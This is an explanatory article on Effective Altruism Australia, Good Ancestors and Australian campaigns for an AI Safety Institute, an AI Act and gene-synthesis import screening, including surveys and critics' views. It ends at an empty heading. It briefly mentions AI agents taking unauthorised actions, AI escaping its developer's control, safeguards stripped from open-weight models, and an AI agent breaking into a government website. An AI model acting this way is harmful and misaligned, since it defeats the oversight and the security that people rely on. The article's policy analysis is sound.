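# Effective Altruism Australia and the Australian effective altruism movement's work on AI policy

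## Effective Altruism Australia and the separate groups that work on AI policy

Effective altruism is a social movement whose members use evidence and reason to find where money and work do the most good. They compare causes by scale (how many individuals a problem affects, and how badly), neglectedness (how little money and attention it already gets) and tractability (how far extra effort would help). Effective Altruism Australia applies the same tests, which have led members of the movement to causes as different as malaria nets, farmed animals, pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI. Two Australian philosophers, Peter Singer and Toby Ord, had a large part in the movement. Effective Altruism Canberra directs newcomers to a talk by Singer, and Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give a tenth of their income to effective charities.

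Effective Altruism Australia (EAA) is the movement's national charity. It raises money for global health and climate programmes and supports local groups. Most of the movement's work on AI policy happens at Good Ancestors, a small policy organisation led by Greg Sadler, and under the name Australians for AI Safety, which publishes open letters to ministers. Another group, AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, brings together people who want to work on AI safety. Some people are involved in several of these groups, which are separate in large part because of tax law.

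### How EAA moves money

Australians usually cannot deduct gifts made directly to foreign charities. EAA has tax-deductible status, so donors can deduct what they give to EAA from their taxable income, and EAA grants the money to a partner abroad. It finds partners mainly through GiveWell, an American evaluator that estimates how much good health charities do per dollar. EAA then checks the evidence for the programme, its cost, how openly the charity shares data, and whether the charity could use more money. Most of its recommendations are backed by several randomised trials. Donors can pick a charity themselves or leave the choice to EAA.

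EAA told the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, that it had granted almost A$20 million since 2017. Giving What We Can puts the total for 2021–22 at more than A$5 million. CivicGraph, a directory of foundations, lists annual giving of $5.2 million without a year, so the 2021–22 figure is more reliable. Until 30 June 2025, EAA also handled Australian gifts made on Giving What We Can's website. Giving What We Can's *Our Partnership Approach in Australia* says the arrangement ended because Giving What We Can wanted to concentrate on its core markets.

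The climate charity, Effective Altruism Australia: Environment, is a separate legal entity. It relies on two outside evaluators, Giving Green and Founders Pledge, according to GiveRadar's *Effective Altruism Australia Environment Ltd*. Its donors cannot choose the final recipient, because environmental charities may not pass on money at a donor's direction. EAA said it chose climate partly because it judged it the most impactful of the causes that already qualified for tax-deductible gifts.

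EAA estimates that in 2025 about $9 reached highly effective charities for every $1 it spent on fundraising, donation processing and outreach. Its conservative figure is $5. These counterfactual estimates are meant to exclude money that donors would have given to such charities anyway. That amount is the hard part to estimate, since nobody can observe what a donor would have done otherwise. Aidan Whitfield, a researcher at Giving What We Can, published a framework for such estimates, *Impact evaluation toolkit for giving multiplier organisations v0.1* (2025).

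One piece of EAA's evidence is a December 2025 test in which it showed some donors a calculator of their gift's likely impact. Those donors made 196 gifts worth A$262,804, while a comparison group that saw the ordinary form made 172 gifts worth A$69,469. EAA took this as proof that its messages change behaviour. That may be true, but the number of gifts barely differed between the groups. The main difference was in the average gift, which was about A$1,341 with the calculator and A$404 without it. With fewer than 200 gifts in each group, a few very large ones could explain most of that gap.

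EAA has also had outside endorsements, though from a small circle of connected organisations. Founders Pledge found EAA highly cost-effective and gave it US$50,000 and €78,000. Giving What We Can used to recommend EAA based on that finding, but stopped when it limited its recommendations to those of evaluators it had investigated itself. Giving What We Can also discloses that its own chief executive once worked on the Founders Pledge evaluation, that its former head of marketing, Grace Adams, became EAA's chief executive in 2025, and that EAA employs Whitfield on a Giving What We Can grant.

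### Local groups, conferences and "EA ANZ"

EAA also supports the Australian effective altruism community. In an undated appeal, it describes 18 local, university and cause-specific groups, a newsletter with more than 6,000 subscribers, career coaching and an annual retreat. Grants from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's international conferences, paid for most of this work. Giving What We Can ranks the Australian community fourth in the world by size, although Australia ranks 55th by population.

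The Centre for Effective Altruism organises the EA Global conferences, while local members organise the EAGx conferences with its money and support. Melbourne has had both. Singer gave the talk *The Most Good You Should Do* at EA Global there in 2015, and EAGxAustralia followed in 2016. The current regional conference is EAGxAustralasia. Its organisers planned the tenth-anniversary edition, *EAGxAustralasia 2026*, for 27–29 November in Melbourne and expected more than 300 people.

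Going by the published descriptions, AI came into these programmes slowly. *Effective Altruism Australia conference* (Betteridge, 2016) mentions Singer, Indigenous health, animal rights and foreign aid, but not AI. By 2023, EAGxAustralia had a keynote panel on policy, *Effective policy in Australia*, with Sadler, an animal welfare scientist and the arms-control scholar Marianne Hanson. On Friday 28 November 2025, AI specialists held their own one-day event, *The AI Safety Unconference, Melbourne 2025*, and *EAGxAustralasia 2025* opened in Melbourne that evening. The unconference's organisers timed it to attract people coming to the larger conference, but they asked participants to know the field already.

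"EA ANZ" is best read as shorthand for the Australian and New Zealand communities together. EAGxAustralasia serves both, and Longterm Wiki's *EAGxAustralasia Conference* preserves EAA's description of it as the main event across the two countries. But New Zealand's community has its own local groups and charitable trust, according to Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Effective Altruism in Aotearoa New Zealand*. It held its first national summit in Christchurch in 2025, with 70 participants.

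The New Zealand trust also raises money for AI safety, which EAA does not. In the 2024–25 financial year its donors gave over NZ$3 million, according to Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Over $3M raised in 2024/25 FY*. Almost NZ$150,000 of that went to protecting the long-term future, a category that includes AI safety, and the trust expected to put most of a further NZ$1.8 million into AI safety, animal welfare or both. The two neighbouring communities have much the same ideas, so it is hard to attribute EAA's narrower range to a lack of interest among donors.

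### The tax rule

An Australian organisation can register as a charity under the Charities Act 2013 for many purposes, including the safety of the Australian public. The Income Tax Assessment Act 1997 gives donors a tax deduction for far fewer purposes. A group that works to prevent nuclear war can therefore be a charity, but the nearest deductible category covers only the welfare of armed forces members and the upkeep of war memorials. EAA's favourite example is the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017 and still could not offer Australian donors a deduction.

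EAA's legal form further limits what it can do. It is a public benevolent institution, a type of charity whose main purpose must be to relieve people in need. The charities regulator holds that such a body may have other purposes only if they are incidental to the main one. EAA worried that even its community managers might not be free to organise events about nuclear war or pandemics. The Law Council of Australia thinks the regulator has misread the law, but EAA told the Commission it could not risk losing its status in a test case. By its own conservative estimate, gifts through EAA protect more than a million people from malaria each year, and it said many of those gifts would stop or go to less effective causes if it lost that status.

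EAA also says it would probably raise money for other causes if donations to them were tax-deductible, so the absence of AI from its fundraising is weak evidence about what its staff think of AI.

In its submission to the Commission's inquiry into philanthropy, EAA proposed an amendment to add a deductible category for reducing "extreme, catastrophic or existential risks", whether natural or human in origin. EAA argued mainly from pandemics and nuclear war, but the wording would also cover AI. Another amendment would extend deductibility from the short-term care of mistreated animals to the prevention of animal suffering generally. EAA also wanted public benevolent institutions to be allowed to have other charitable purposes. It accepted that opening deductibility to every charity might cost the government too much revenue, and proposed starting with the causes where it thought each dollar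 did the most good.

These requests had mainstream support. In 2010 the Commission itself had recommended gradually widening eligibility for deductible gifts, and in 2013 a government working group wanted to include all registered charities, with limits for religion, child care and schooling. Good Ancestors says it has since secured recommendations in government reviews on deductible gifts for animal welfare and catastrophic risk reduction, though these recommendations are not law. Philanthropy Australia's *2025 Annual Review* (2025) lists advocacy for a new deductible category, along with a joint campaign called Unlock the DGR (for deductible gift recipient, the legal term).

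Donations to AI policy work are not tax-deductible. Good Ancestors' *Donation FAQs* tells donors this and suggests that they give less, by the amount a deduction would have saved them. Someone on the top tax rate of 45% would then give $550 instead of $1,000. For a donor on that rate, each dollar given to Good Ancestors costs almost twice as much after tax as a dollar given to EAA.

### Where Good Ancestors came from

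The Institute for Effective Policy began with money from an American blog, Astral Codex Ten. In December 2021 the blog's *ACX Grants Results* announced US$90,000 for "NA", an Australian political operative who commented on the blog, "to buy a year of his time". The blog's author, Scott Alexander, admitted that he had no idea yet what to do with him. NA was Nathan Ashby, who within a year had founded the institute with Austen Erickson and Susan Pennings. By then they were trying to amend a bill on the government's disaster fund so that the fund could also pay for work on longer-term risks, according to a report from the blog archived in Scene Wiki's *Nathan Ashby*.

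In November 2022, when Ashby's institute was up and running, Good Ancestors already existed as the Good Ancestors Project. Nathan Sherburn and Bradley Tjandra had co-founded its operations side, which handled grants and employment for other projects, and Sadler was leading its policy work. Alexander later wrote, in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, that Ashby's project "turned into Good Ancestors" after some trials, and elsewhere he calls it the same organisation under a new name and new leadership. Given the overlap, it seems that the two efforts merged or that one took over the other's role. According to Manifund, which hosts the grant, Ashby recommended Sadler to continue his work. Alexander's programme gave Sadler US$65,000 in 2024 and the same again in 2025.

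Larger sums came from Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving. It reports two grants to Good Ancestors totalling US$582,000 over two years, under its programme on risks from advanced AI. Longterm Wiki's *Good Ancestors Policy* puts the amount at US$580,236 and the date at December 2024, and lists a separate grant of US$171,000 that year. The British government's AI security institute has also paid Good Ancestors for research on new AI risks.

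Good Ancestors says that about 80% of its effort goes to AI safety and the rest to pandemics and other catastrophic risks. It also says it does not want more than half its funding to come from any one donor. That aim is demanding because the two Open Philanthropy grants, spread evenly, come to about US$290,000 a year. Good Ancestors would need at least as much again from other donors, and a grant of US$65,000 covers less than a quarter of that. It attributes part of the difficulty to charity law and the lack of large Australian philanthropists.

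Sadler is the closest link to EAA. He spent about 15 years in the public service, partly in national security, and advised a Home Affairs minister. He has been EAA's secretary, he founded its climate charity, and Good Ancestors lists EAA among the organisations where he sits on a board or advisory board. Luke Freeman ran Giving What We Can and sat on the board of Good Ancestors before he joined its staff. Sherburn is still on the team. Emily Grundy, another recent recruit, came from AI governance research at MIT and had earlier worked at a behavioural research group whose co-founder, Michael Noetel, chaired EAA. In 2022 Good Ancestors ran a Sydney office used by people from EAA, Giving What We Can and AI Safety Support, which helps researchers enter the field. There is also overlap with Australians for AI Safety, since Sadler, as chief executive of Good Ancestors, and Ord both supplied statements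 for its 2025 election campaign.

AI Safety Australia and New Zealand is a group for people who want to prevent existential risk from AI, according to Chris Leong's *AI Safety Australia and New Zealand*. Leong and Yanni Kyriacos ran it in their spare time until a grant let Kyriacos go full-time in May 2024. Kyriacos reported that over the next eleven months the newsletter grew from 118 to 454 subscribers and meetups in six cities drew more than 350 people. The group also opened a shared workspace in Sydney and helped Good Ancestors find people for its online events on AI regulation, where the two largest audiences were 23 and 21. The group was short of money, and in 2025 Kyriacos appealed for US$121,070 to avoid going back to volunteers only. In 2026 it was organising a conference in New Zealand.

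### Should a giving movement turn to AI policy?

Sadler thinks it should, and his argument is more about governments than AI. Posting on the movement's online forum as Greg S, he pointed out that many countries could each pay for all the world's missing bed nets on their own if they were motivated enough. He compared the movement with Save the Children, which he thought had fewer people and less money yet could reach the leaders of dozens of countries. He argued that effective altruists had passed up that kind of influence by splitting into small bodies that cannot claim one another's successes. On AI, he wanted members to move some of their time from "scouting", or searching for problems and answers, to "soldiering", the tedious work of getting known answers adopted.

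The comparison makes his case look somewhat stronger than it is. Hardly anyone lobbies against children, whereas the Senate inquiry where Good Ancestors gave evidence also heard from Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Australian tax law also makes the unity he wants difficult, because it gives EAA a strong reason to stay separate from the work he now does full-time.

In an update that Scene Wiki's *Good Ancestors* reproduces, Alexander gives three reasons why Australia in particular is worth the money. Middle-sized countries have a say in international standards, companies will usually follow any tolerable rule in a sizeable market, and AI safety is so poorly funded compared with government programmes that one national institute would noticeably enlarge the field. The argument about markets is probably the weakest for Australia, since a company that dislikes a rule can release its product there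 late or not at all. The argument about an institute requires only that the government spend a modest sum, regardless of Australia's influence in the world.

Much of the case against can be made from EAA's own standards. EAA asks people to give because trials have shown that a programme works. No one can run such a trial on lobbying, and Good Ancestors says that it cannot share all the evidence for its methods in public. Sadler credited the community with making AI safety respectable among senior Australian officials, but wrote that the counterfactual is hard to calculate. EAA gave a partial answer to the Productivity Commission, saying that a sensible donor might hold some safe investments and some long shots, and that evaluators can estimate the size of a policy win and discount it by the odds of achieving it. That approach works for donors who know which kind of gift they are making, but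 it is riskier for a charity that built its reputation on proven programmes.

Grace Adams has speculated in a post that Peter Singer shapes how Australians see effective altruism, because so many university-educated people know his work. If she is right, the public associates the movement with global poverty and animals, and a campaign on AI needs more explaining. When EAA's people launched the climate fund, they thought Australians would accept work on climate change but not on other catastrophic risks.

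The objection that AI work takes money from malaria nets is weaker in Australia than it sounds, because the largest known grants to Good Ancestors came from an American funder's AI budget and the tax rule already steers ordinary Australian donors towards health and climate. The causes compete more for people than for money. Freeman used to run an organisation that persuades people to give, and Sadler, who set up EAA's climate charity, now spends his working week on policy.

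## What the campaign asked of government, and its reasons

Australians for AI Safety published its first open letter in July 2023, while the government was taking comments on a discussion paper about safe and responsible AI. The letter was addressed to Ed Husic, then the minister for industry and science. *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023) lists its four requests, none of which needed a new law: that Husic recognise the catastrophic and existential risks of AI, deal with those risks alongside better-known ones despite the uncertainty, work with other countries on governance, and support safety research. In Australians for AI Safety's *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, Sadler accused Husic of dismissing such dangers as "darkly negative".

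Good Ancestors also ran workshops to help people write their own submissions. About 50 people had attended by the time the letter came out, and about 70% said they would otherwise have been unlikely to submit anything. Taken at face value, that means at most about 35 extra submissions, because some of those people may never have finished one.

Good Ancestors went further in its own submission, *Safe and Responsible AI*. It asked for a national laboratory to assess and build safe AI models, and for a legal system that holds people accountable for harm their AI causes. These proposals later became the campaign's two main requests, an AI Safety Institute and an AI Act.

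### From a safety institute to an AI Act

In May 2024 Australia and other governments committed in the Seoul Declaration to "create or expand" AI safety institutes, which gave the campaign a promise to hold ministers to. More than 40 experts asked for an institute in a joint submission to a Senate inquiry on AI. According to Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* (2024), Sadler testified in August alongside Soroush Pour, chief executive of Harmony Intelligence. Pour told the senators that an institute would help create an export industry. His company tests advanced AI models, so he had both expertise and a commercial interest in that outcome. Lee Hickin, a Microsoft executive, also told the committee that Australia would benefit from joining the network of institutes.

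Later in 2024 the Treasury asked whether consumer law was adequate for AI. Good Ancestors' *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* argues that developers should bear more responsibility. A business that uses an AI model usually cannot inspect or repair it, so making that business liable does little to make the model safer. Good Ancestors also urged officials to plan for the AI systems of the next few years. It was unimpressed with the result, and complained in an email, later released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, that the Treasury's worked example of AI risk was a robot vacuum cleaner bumping into furniture.

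For the 2025–26 budget, Good Ancestors asked for $8–50 million a year for an institute. Its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* argues, largely on economic grounds, that an institute would reassure a nervous public, which would then adopt AI faster, and that it would help Australian firms sell tools for testing AI.

The campaign's next open letter, in March 2025, was aimed at whoever won the coming federal election. Its signatories included Toby Ord, Yanni Kyriacos and Paul Salmon, a professor who studies human factors in safety. They asked for two things:

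- An AI Safety Institute, which the campaign described as an independent, well-funded body to test the most advanced models, research risks and advise government.
- An AI Act, which would place mandatory guardrails and clear liability on those who develop or deploy high-risk and general-purpose AI. (General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks.)

Husic had already consulted on mandatory guardrails. Australians for AI Safety's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025) called for the next Parliament to act on that work and described Australia as the only Seoul signatory without an AI safety institute.

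It also published a scorecard of where parties and candidates stood. Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* lists the Greens, the Animal Justice Party, the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party and Trumpet of Patriots, a right-wing populist party, as the only parties that fully backed both policies. Senator David Pocock and other independents also endorsed them. The Libertarians generally opposed them as "government schemes". The policies had supporters on both the left and the right, but these did not include Labor or the Coalition, the only groups with a realistic chance of governing.

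Labor won, and on 14 May the campaign sent the letter to the new industry minister, Tim Ayres, and his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton. Hundreds of people had signed by then, according to Australians for AI Safety's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025).

Sadler thought an AI safety institute would be easier to achieve than an AI Act. In *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (The Strategist, 2025), he wrote that an Act had merit but might face "a rocky political path", a risk that an institute did not carry. An American industry association, whose members included Amazon, Google and Meta, had complained to the Trump administration about Australia's proposed rules.

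Good Ancestors set out a longer programme, for 2025 to 2028, in its *Australian AI Policy White Paper*. Besides the institute and the Act, it recommended a stronger voluntary safety standard, a bid to host an international AI summit, and public investment in computing infrastructure. For later years it proposed a global treaty that would cap how capable AI systems may become, share the benefits, and stop AI companies from becoming more powerful than countries.

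The white paper justifies its urgency by saying that "markets" expect AI with human-like cognitive abilities within the current term of government. When Good Ancestors repeated this claim in a later submission, it cited a question about "weakly general" AI on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts. "Weakly general" AI is a lower standard than the white paper's wording suggests.

### The stress test

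By mid-2025 the government's economic advisers wanted to pause work on mandatory guardrails until someone had checked which AI risks existing law already covered. Good Ancestors did its own check and published it in August as the AI Legislation Stress Test.

It used the method of Britain's National Risk Assessment, which scores each threat by how likely it is and how much damage it would do. Sixty-four experts in AI, public policy, security and law assessed five threats. Two involve AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. An agent may do its assigned task badly, or competently do something nobody authorised. A third threat comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. The other two are AI that gives people access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and AI that escapes its developer's control.

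Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Department of Home Affairs on cyber security, gives these results:

| Threat | Current measures inadequate | Moderate or worse harm likely within five years | Significant or worse harm if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Misuse of open-weight models | 86% | 52% | 67% |
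| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% |

"Likely" means a chance of at least 55%. Moderate harm starts at about nine deaths or $20 million in economic cost, and significant harm at 41 deaths or $200 million. More than half the experts thought loss of control would be catastrophic if it happened, causing over 1,000 deaths or $20 billion in damage.

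Financial loss alone could meet a threshold, and one bad software failure at a large company could cost $20 million, so the 71% for unreliable agents is not a forecast of deaths. The panel was also Good Ancestors' own, and at least two contributors, Alexander Saeri and Jamie Freestone, later signed one of the campaign's letters. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), written for The Strategist by the people who wrote the stress test, compared loss of control with a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence. But past pandemics give some idea of how often to expect one, and the experts had no such record for loss of control.

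The experts largely accepted that the medicines regulator should handle AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator AI in aircraft, but they thought nobody was responsible for the general-purpose model these uses are built on. In Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), Sadler compared leaving that responsibility to the businesses that use AI to making Australians fit their own airbags.

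The AI Act that Good Ancestors proposed to fill this gap had three parts. Leading developers would have to publish their safety procedures and a report card on each model's abilities and risks. A minister or regulator could make recognised international standards binding as they emerged, without returning to Parliament each time. Open-weight models would need more robust safeguards than others, because their developers cannot recall them once released.

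### Gene synthesis screening

The letter of 4 May 2026 made a much narrower request. Good Ancestors coordinated the letter and sent it to Julie Collins, the agriculture minister, whose department uses biosecurity law to control what enters Australia.

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA and RNA for vaccines, crops and medical research, but the same materials could help someone build a pathogen. The signatories argued that the main barrier used to be rare expertise, and that AI has lowered it. They cited a test in which an AI model did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures, and a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. They also relied on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which lists Good Ancestors among its civil society reviewers. Even with AI advice, an attacker would still need the physical material, and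 the signatories saw imports as the place to intercept it.

Many large suppliers already check orders for dangerous sequences, but Australian import permits do not require buyers to use a supplier that does. The Director of Biosecurity can attach conditions to these permits under existing law. The signatories made three recommendations:

1. Every import permit for synthetic DNA or RNA should require a supplier that screens orders and, when it finds a sequence of concern, verifies who the customer is and whether the purchase is legitimate.
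2. The department should give priority to higher-risk applicants when it applies its "fit and proper person" test, a government background check, and should publish criteria for using it.
3. The department should review the whole regime with other agencies, the AI Safety Institute and outside experts, covering domestic production and the benchtop machines that make DNA.

The signatories argued that the change would put no extra burden on researchers, businesses or the regulator, because suppliers screen by computer before dispatch, free tools exist, and the biggest companies already do it. That is probably true of screening itself, but not of the whole package. Someone has to confirm that suppliers comply, background checks take officials' time, and a laboratory whose supplier does not screen would have to find another. Still, these burdens look small. The signatories cited a British cost-benefit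 analysis from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, whose director of biosecurity policy, Cassidy Nelson, is the first signatory.

More than 125 people signed, including specialists in biosecurity and public health, the federal MP Kate Chaney, Ord, several members of PauseAI Australia and an Anthropic employee. Nathan Sherburn signed as chief technology officer of EAA. Teachers, students and many people who gave only their names also signed, so the total is a better measure of the campaign's reach than of expert agreement.

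The letter also fitted the government's approach. The National AI Plan of December 2025 makes regulators responsible for AI harms in their own fields, and *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, mentions a multi-agency group on synthetic biology and AI. The signatories' request was the campaign's most practical, because a regulator could meet it by using a power it already had, without an AI Act.

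### The argument, premise by premise

The campaign's case starts from the claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Besides the stress test, the evidence for this includes a survey of 272 experts in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The risks surely overlap, but a figure that high suggests that the bar for "catastrophic" was low or the panel was unusually worried. The survey also comes from the MIT group where Saeri works. Good Ancestors told the government in February 2026 that some researchers take loss of control seriously while others find it implausible.

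The campaign's case does not depend on the high estimates, however. Jenna Ong, a Canberra organiser, said in 2023 that she did not know whether AI was an existential risk but thought "common-sense mitigations" were worthwhile. A small but real chance of disaster is enough to justify minor precautions, such as a modest institute or a condition on import permits. A treaty that caps the abilities of AI would mean giving up far more, so it would require much stronger evidence of danger.

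The second premise, that current law leaves gaps, is better supported, because the campaign can name powers that no regulator has. But not every gap needs an AI Act. The gene synthesis letter shows that an existing regulator can address part of the top-priority threat in the stress test.

Foreign companies build nearly all the leading AI models, which raises the question of whether a middle-sized country can do anything useful. "I don't think Australia is powerless," Good Ancestors wrote to Charlton's office in July 2025, pointing to the country's reputation in car, drug and aviation safety. It suggested that Australia could "invent the airbags and crumple zones of AI" by funding technical research. Like Scott Alexander's case for funding work in Australia, this argument is more convincing for research than for binding rules on foreign developers.

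### The aviation comparison

The last premise is that safety rules build the trust people need before they will use AI. The campaign often compares AI to aviation. People board planes because they trust the system of standards and inspections behind them, and the March 2025 signatories argued that Australians hesitate over AI because it has no similar system. Good Ancestors hoped for an AI version of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty under which countries agree on common aviation standards.

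The comparison with aviation works for incident reporting. Aircraft operators must tell a national investigator about accidents and serious incidents, and Good Ancestors wants a similar system for AI. The comparison works less well for standards. Good Ancestors' *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026) concedes that there are no agreed tests, performance thresholds or certification claims for AI models. An aviation inspector can check a part against a specification, while an AI regulator would first have to help write one. A law that made recognised standards binding would at first have few to adopt, which is a good reason to begin with disclosure and incident reports.

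In a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) compares this with expert assessments that put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than the risk from flying. That ratio depends on how accurate the experts are, because the flying figure comes from counting deaths while the AI figure comes from judgements about disasters that may never happen.

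### What the public wants, and whether trust drives adoption

The campaign's preferred survey is an earlier one from the same university. In early 2024, Noetel, Saeri and Graham reported in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* that 80% of Australians thought preventing catastrophic risks from advanced AI should be a global priority on par with pandemics and nuclear war. The sample was nationally representative, and AcademicJobs gives its size as 1,141. Respondents also said the government's top focus should be preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes".

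Two of the three researchers have close links to the campaign. Saeri was listed as a Good Ancestors contact for the 2023 letter, Michael Noetel has chaired EAA, and both signed the 2026 letter. These links are a reason to look closely at the questions, though not to doubt the counting. People can easily agree that preventing a catastrophe should be a priority when the question doesn't include the trade-offs. In a comment under *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, one of the researchers said they did not know whether making the trade-offs clearer would have changed the answers.

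The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation, has published a survey that did mention a trade-off. Talbot Mills Research surveyed 2,010 adults online in January 2026 for the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026). Of these, 53% preferred "a balanced approach" that protects people but allows innovation, 36% wanted strict rules even if they slow innovation, and 5% wanted minimal rules. When the pollsters asked the balanced group which way they leaned, the total for strict rules rose to 69%. Support for regulation therefore remained high when the question mentioned slower innovation, although this survey also comes from a group that campaigns for AI rules.

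Catastrophe is much less prominent in Minderoo's results. When respondents were asked to name the biggest risk of AI in their own words, 22% said job losses and 10% said loss of control or misaligned AI. When the pollsters read out 17 possible concerns, 68% worried about AI becoming conscious and surpassing human control, but that ranked second from the bottom. Australians seem to want AI regulated mainly because of jobs, privacy, crime and fake content. A safety institute focused on extreme risks would address only some of those concerns.

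The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), which comes from outside these campaigns, reports that the share of Australians who said the risks of AI outweigh the benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026. Minderoo's figure was 46%, but 21% of its respondents were unsure, while the other answers in Lowy's published results add up to almost 100%.

Worry about AI is not evidence that regulation would make people use it more. Two-thirds of respondents in an earlier Minderoo survey said clear laws would make them more likely to trust AI, according to the Harden Murrumburrah Express, but they were predicting their own feelings, and trusting AI is not the same as using it. Good Ancestors cites a University of Melbourne finding that only 36% of Australians are willing to trust AI, yet half already use it regularly. Distrust may still keep some people from using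 AI. In Minderoo's survey, 80% of non-users thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 52% of users. But non-users are also much older on average, and using AI may make people more comfortable with it.

The economic figure is weaker still. The white paper cites the Tech Council of Australia for a "2.6x opportunity from higher trust". The budget submission describes the same gap as a 156% difference in annual value by 2030 between fast and slow adoption. Trust is only one of many things that could affect the speed of adoption, along with price, skills and product quality.

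Good Ancestors' consumer law submission also complicates the claim, because it argued that businesses feel pressure to adopt AI even when they cannot assess or manage the risks. If so, some firms are adopting AI too readily, and good safety rules might slow them down.

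## Who disagreed, and how far government policy moved

The government agreed with the campaign that people will not use AI they distrust, but for a long time it did not accept that trust required new law. The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and regulators, with an AI Safety Institute to advise them. An AI agent then broke into a government website. In November 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised a dedicated regulator and binding duties for the companies that build the most advanced models. These commitments were close to what the campaign had wanted since the 2025 election.

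### The case for relying on existing laws

Charlton gave the fullest defence of the plan in *Keynote speech to the HTI Symposium on Regulatory Certainty for AI Adoption*, in the months after its release. He opposed a central AI authority because AI will touch every part of government, so a single agency would overlap with every other regulator, and some of them might stop treating AI as their job. He also opposed an AI Act, which he said "could be out of date the moment it gets passed" because AI moves so fast. He wanted each agency to be responsible for AI in its own field, with the institute giving them all technical help.

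The first reason is a good one for most uses of AI. A lending model, a diagnostic tool and a rostering system cause different problems, and people who know banking, medicine and workplaces are the best judges of them. By the time of the plan, the medicines regulator had reviewed its rules on AI in medical devices, and the Treasury had concluded that consumer law protects buyers of AI products as well as other consumers. The argument is much weaker for the general-purpose models on which such products are built. The experts in Good Ancestors' stress test thought nobody was responsible for those models. Under the plan, regulators would report gaps in the law to the institute, which could advise ministers but could not fill the gaps itself.

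The worry about speed applies more to technical detail than to basic duties, and Good Ancestors' proposal to let a minister update the standards would largely address it. Charlton left some room for legislation, since he was explaining why the government had not legislated "up to this point". In the plan published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the government also promises that it "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proves necessary.

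The views of Ed Husic, the minister until May 2025, are less clear. The campaign accused him of dismissing catastrophic risk as "darkly negative", but its evidence is two words quoted by an opponent. As minister he later consulted on mandatory guardrails, and Australia joined the Seoul Declaration during his term, so he probably did not think the whole subject was scaremongering.

### Investment, present harms and a pause

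Industry's main objection to binding rules is that they cost money and drive investment elsewhere. Australia attracted US$6.7 billion in data centre investment in 2024, the second-highest figure in the world, according to the Australian Government's (2026) reply to the Senate inquiry on AI. Local firms would also be left with older tools than their competitors abroad if developers released models late in Australia.

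This objection is mainly to binding duties, not to the AI Safety Institute, which the Business Council of Australia had itself called for. Industry and the campaign disagree in particular about whether such duties would keep developers away. The government attributes Australia's appeal to its land, renewable energy, location, stability and clear legal protections. A duty to report serious incidents would have little effect on any of these. Labor has since gone further and presented rules as a help to investors. Its *AI in Australia's interests* (2026) promises that new AI standards will "speed up approvals" by making it simpler to show compliance. That may be optimistic, but one clear set of requirements could well cost a company less than years of uncertainty.

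Other critics think catastrophe gets too much attention compared with harms people already suffer. Charlton said workers and unions had told him about call-centre staff losing their jobs to chatbots, algorithms that fire gig drivers, and warehouses that track every movement. The National AI Plan also lists AI-enabled abuse of women and girls and the misuse of First Nations people's cultural property as harms. In techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*, a union representative welcomed the institute as a way to hold developers to Australian law, but said "too many livelihoods have been stolen" in the development of AI models.

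The best argument for starting with these harms is that the victims can be found and asked whether a remedy worked. The institute must also cover both the dangerous abilities of models and the everyday harms of AI products, and a specialist testing whether models can help make bioweapons can't examine biased hiring software at the same time. The campaign could reply that discrimination and privacy already have regulators, while nobody else in the Australian government had the job of testing advanced models. I find no sign that unions oppose such testing, and independent checks on developers would serve both groups. The unions and the campaign disagree mostly about what should come first when money is short.

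PauseAI Australia wants more than the campaign does. It belongs to an international movement that wants governments to halt development of the most powerful AI until someone can show how to control it. On this view, tests and incident reports are useful only if somebody can fix the problems they reveal, and test results for an uncontrollable system would come too late. But a pause in Australia would stop very little without an agreement that included the United States and China.

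Good Ancestors also wants an eventual treaty to cap what AI systems can do. The two groups therefore disagree more about how long the world can rely on testing and ordinary regulation than about the final goal. They can also work together, as when PauseAI Australia's director, Peter Horniak, and its co-lead, Michael Huang, signed the campaign's 2026 letter on gene synthesis.

### From an institute to a promised regulator

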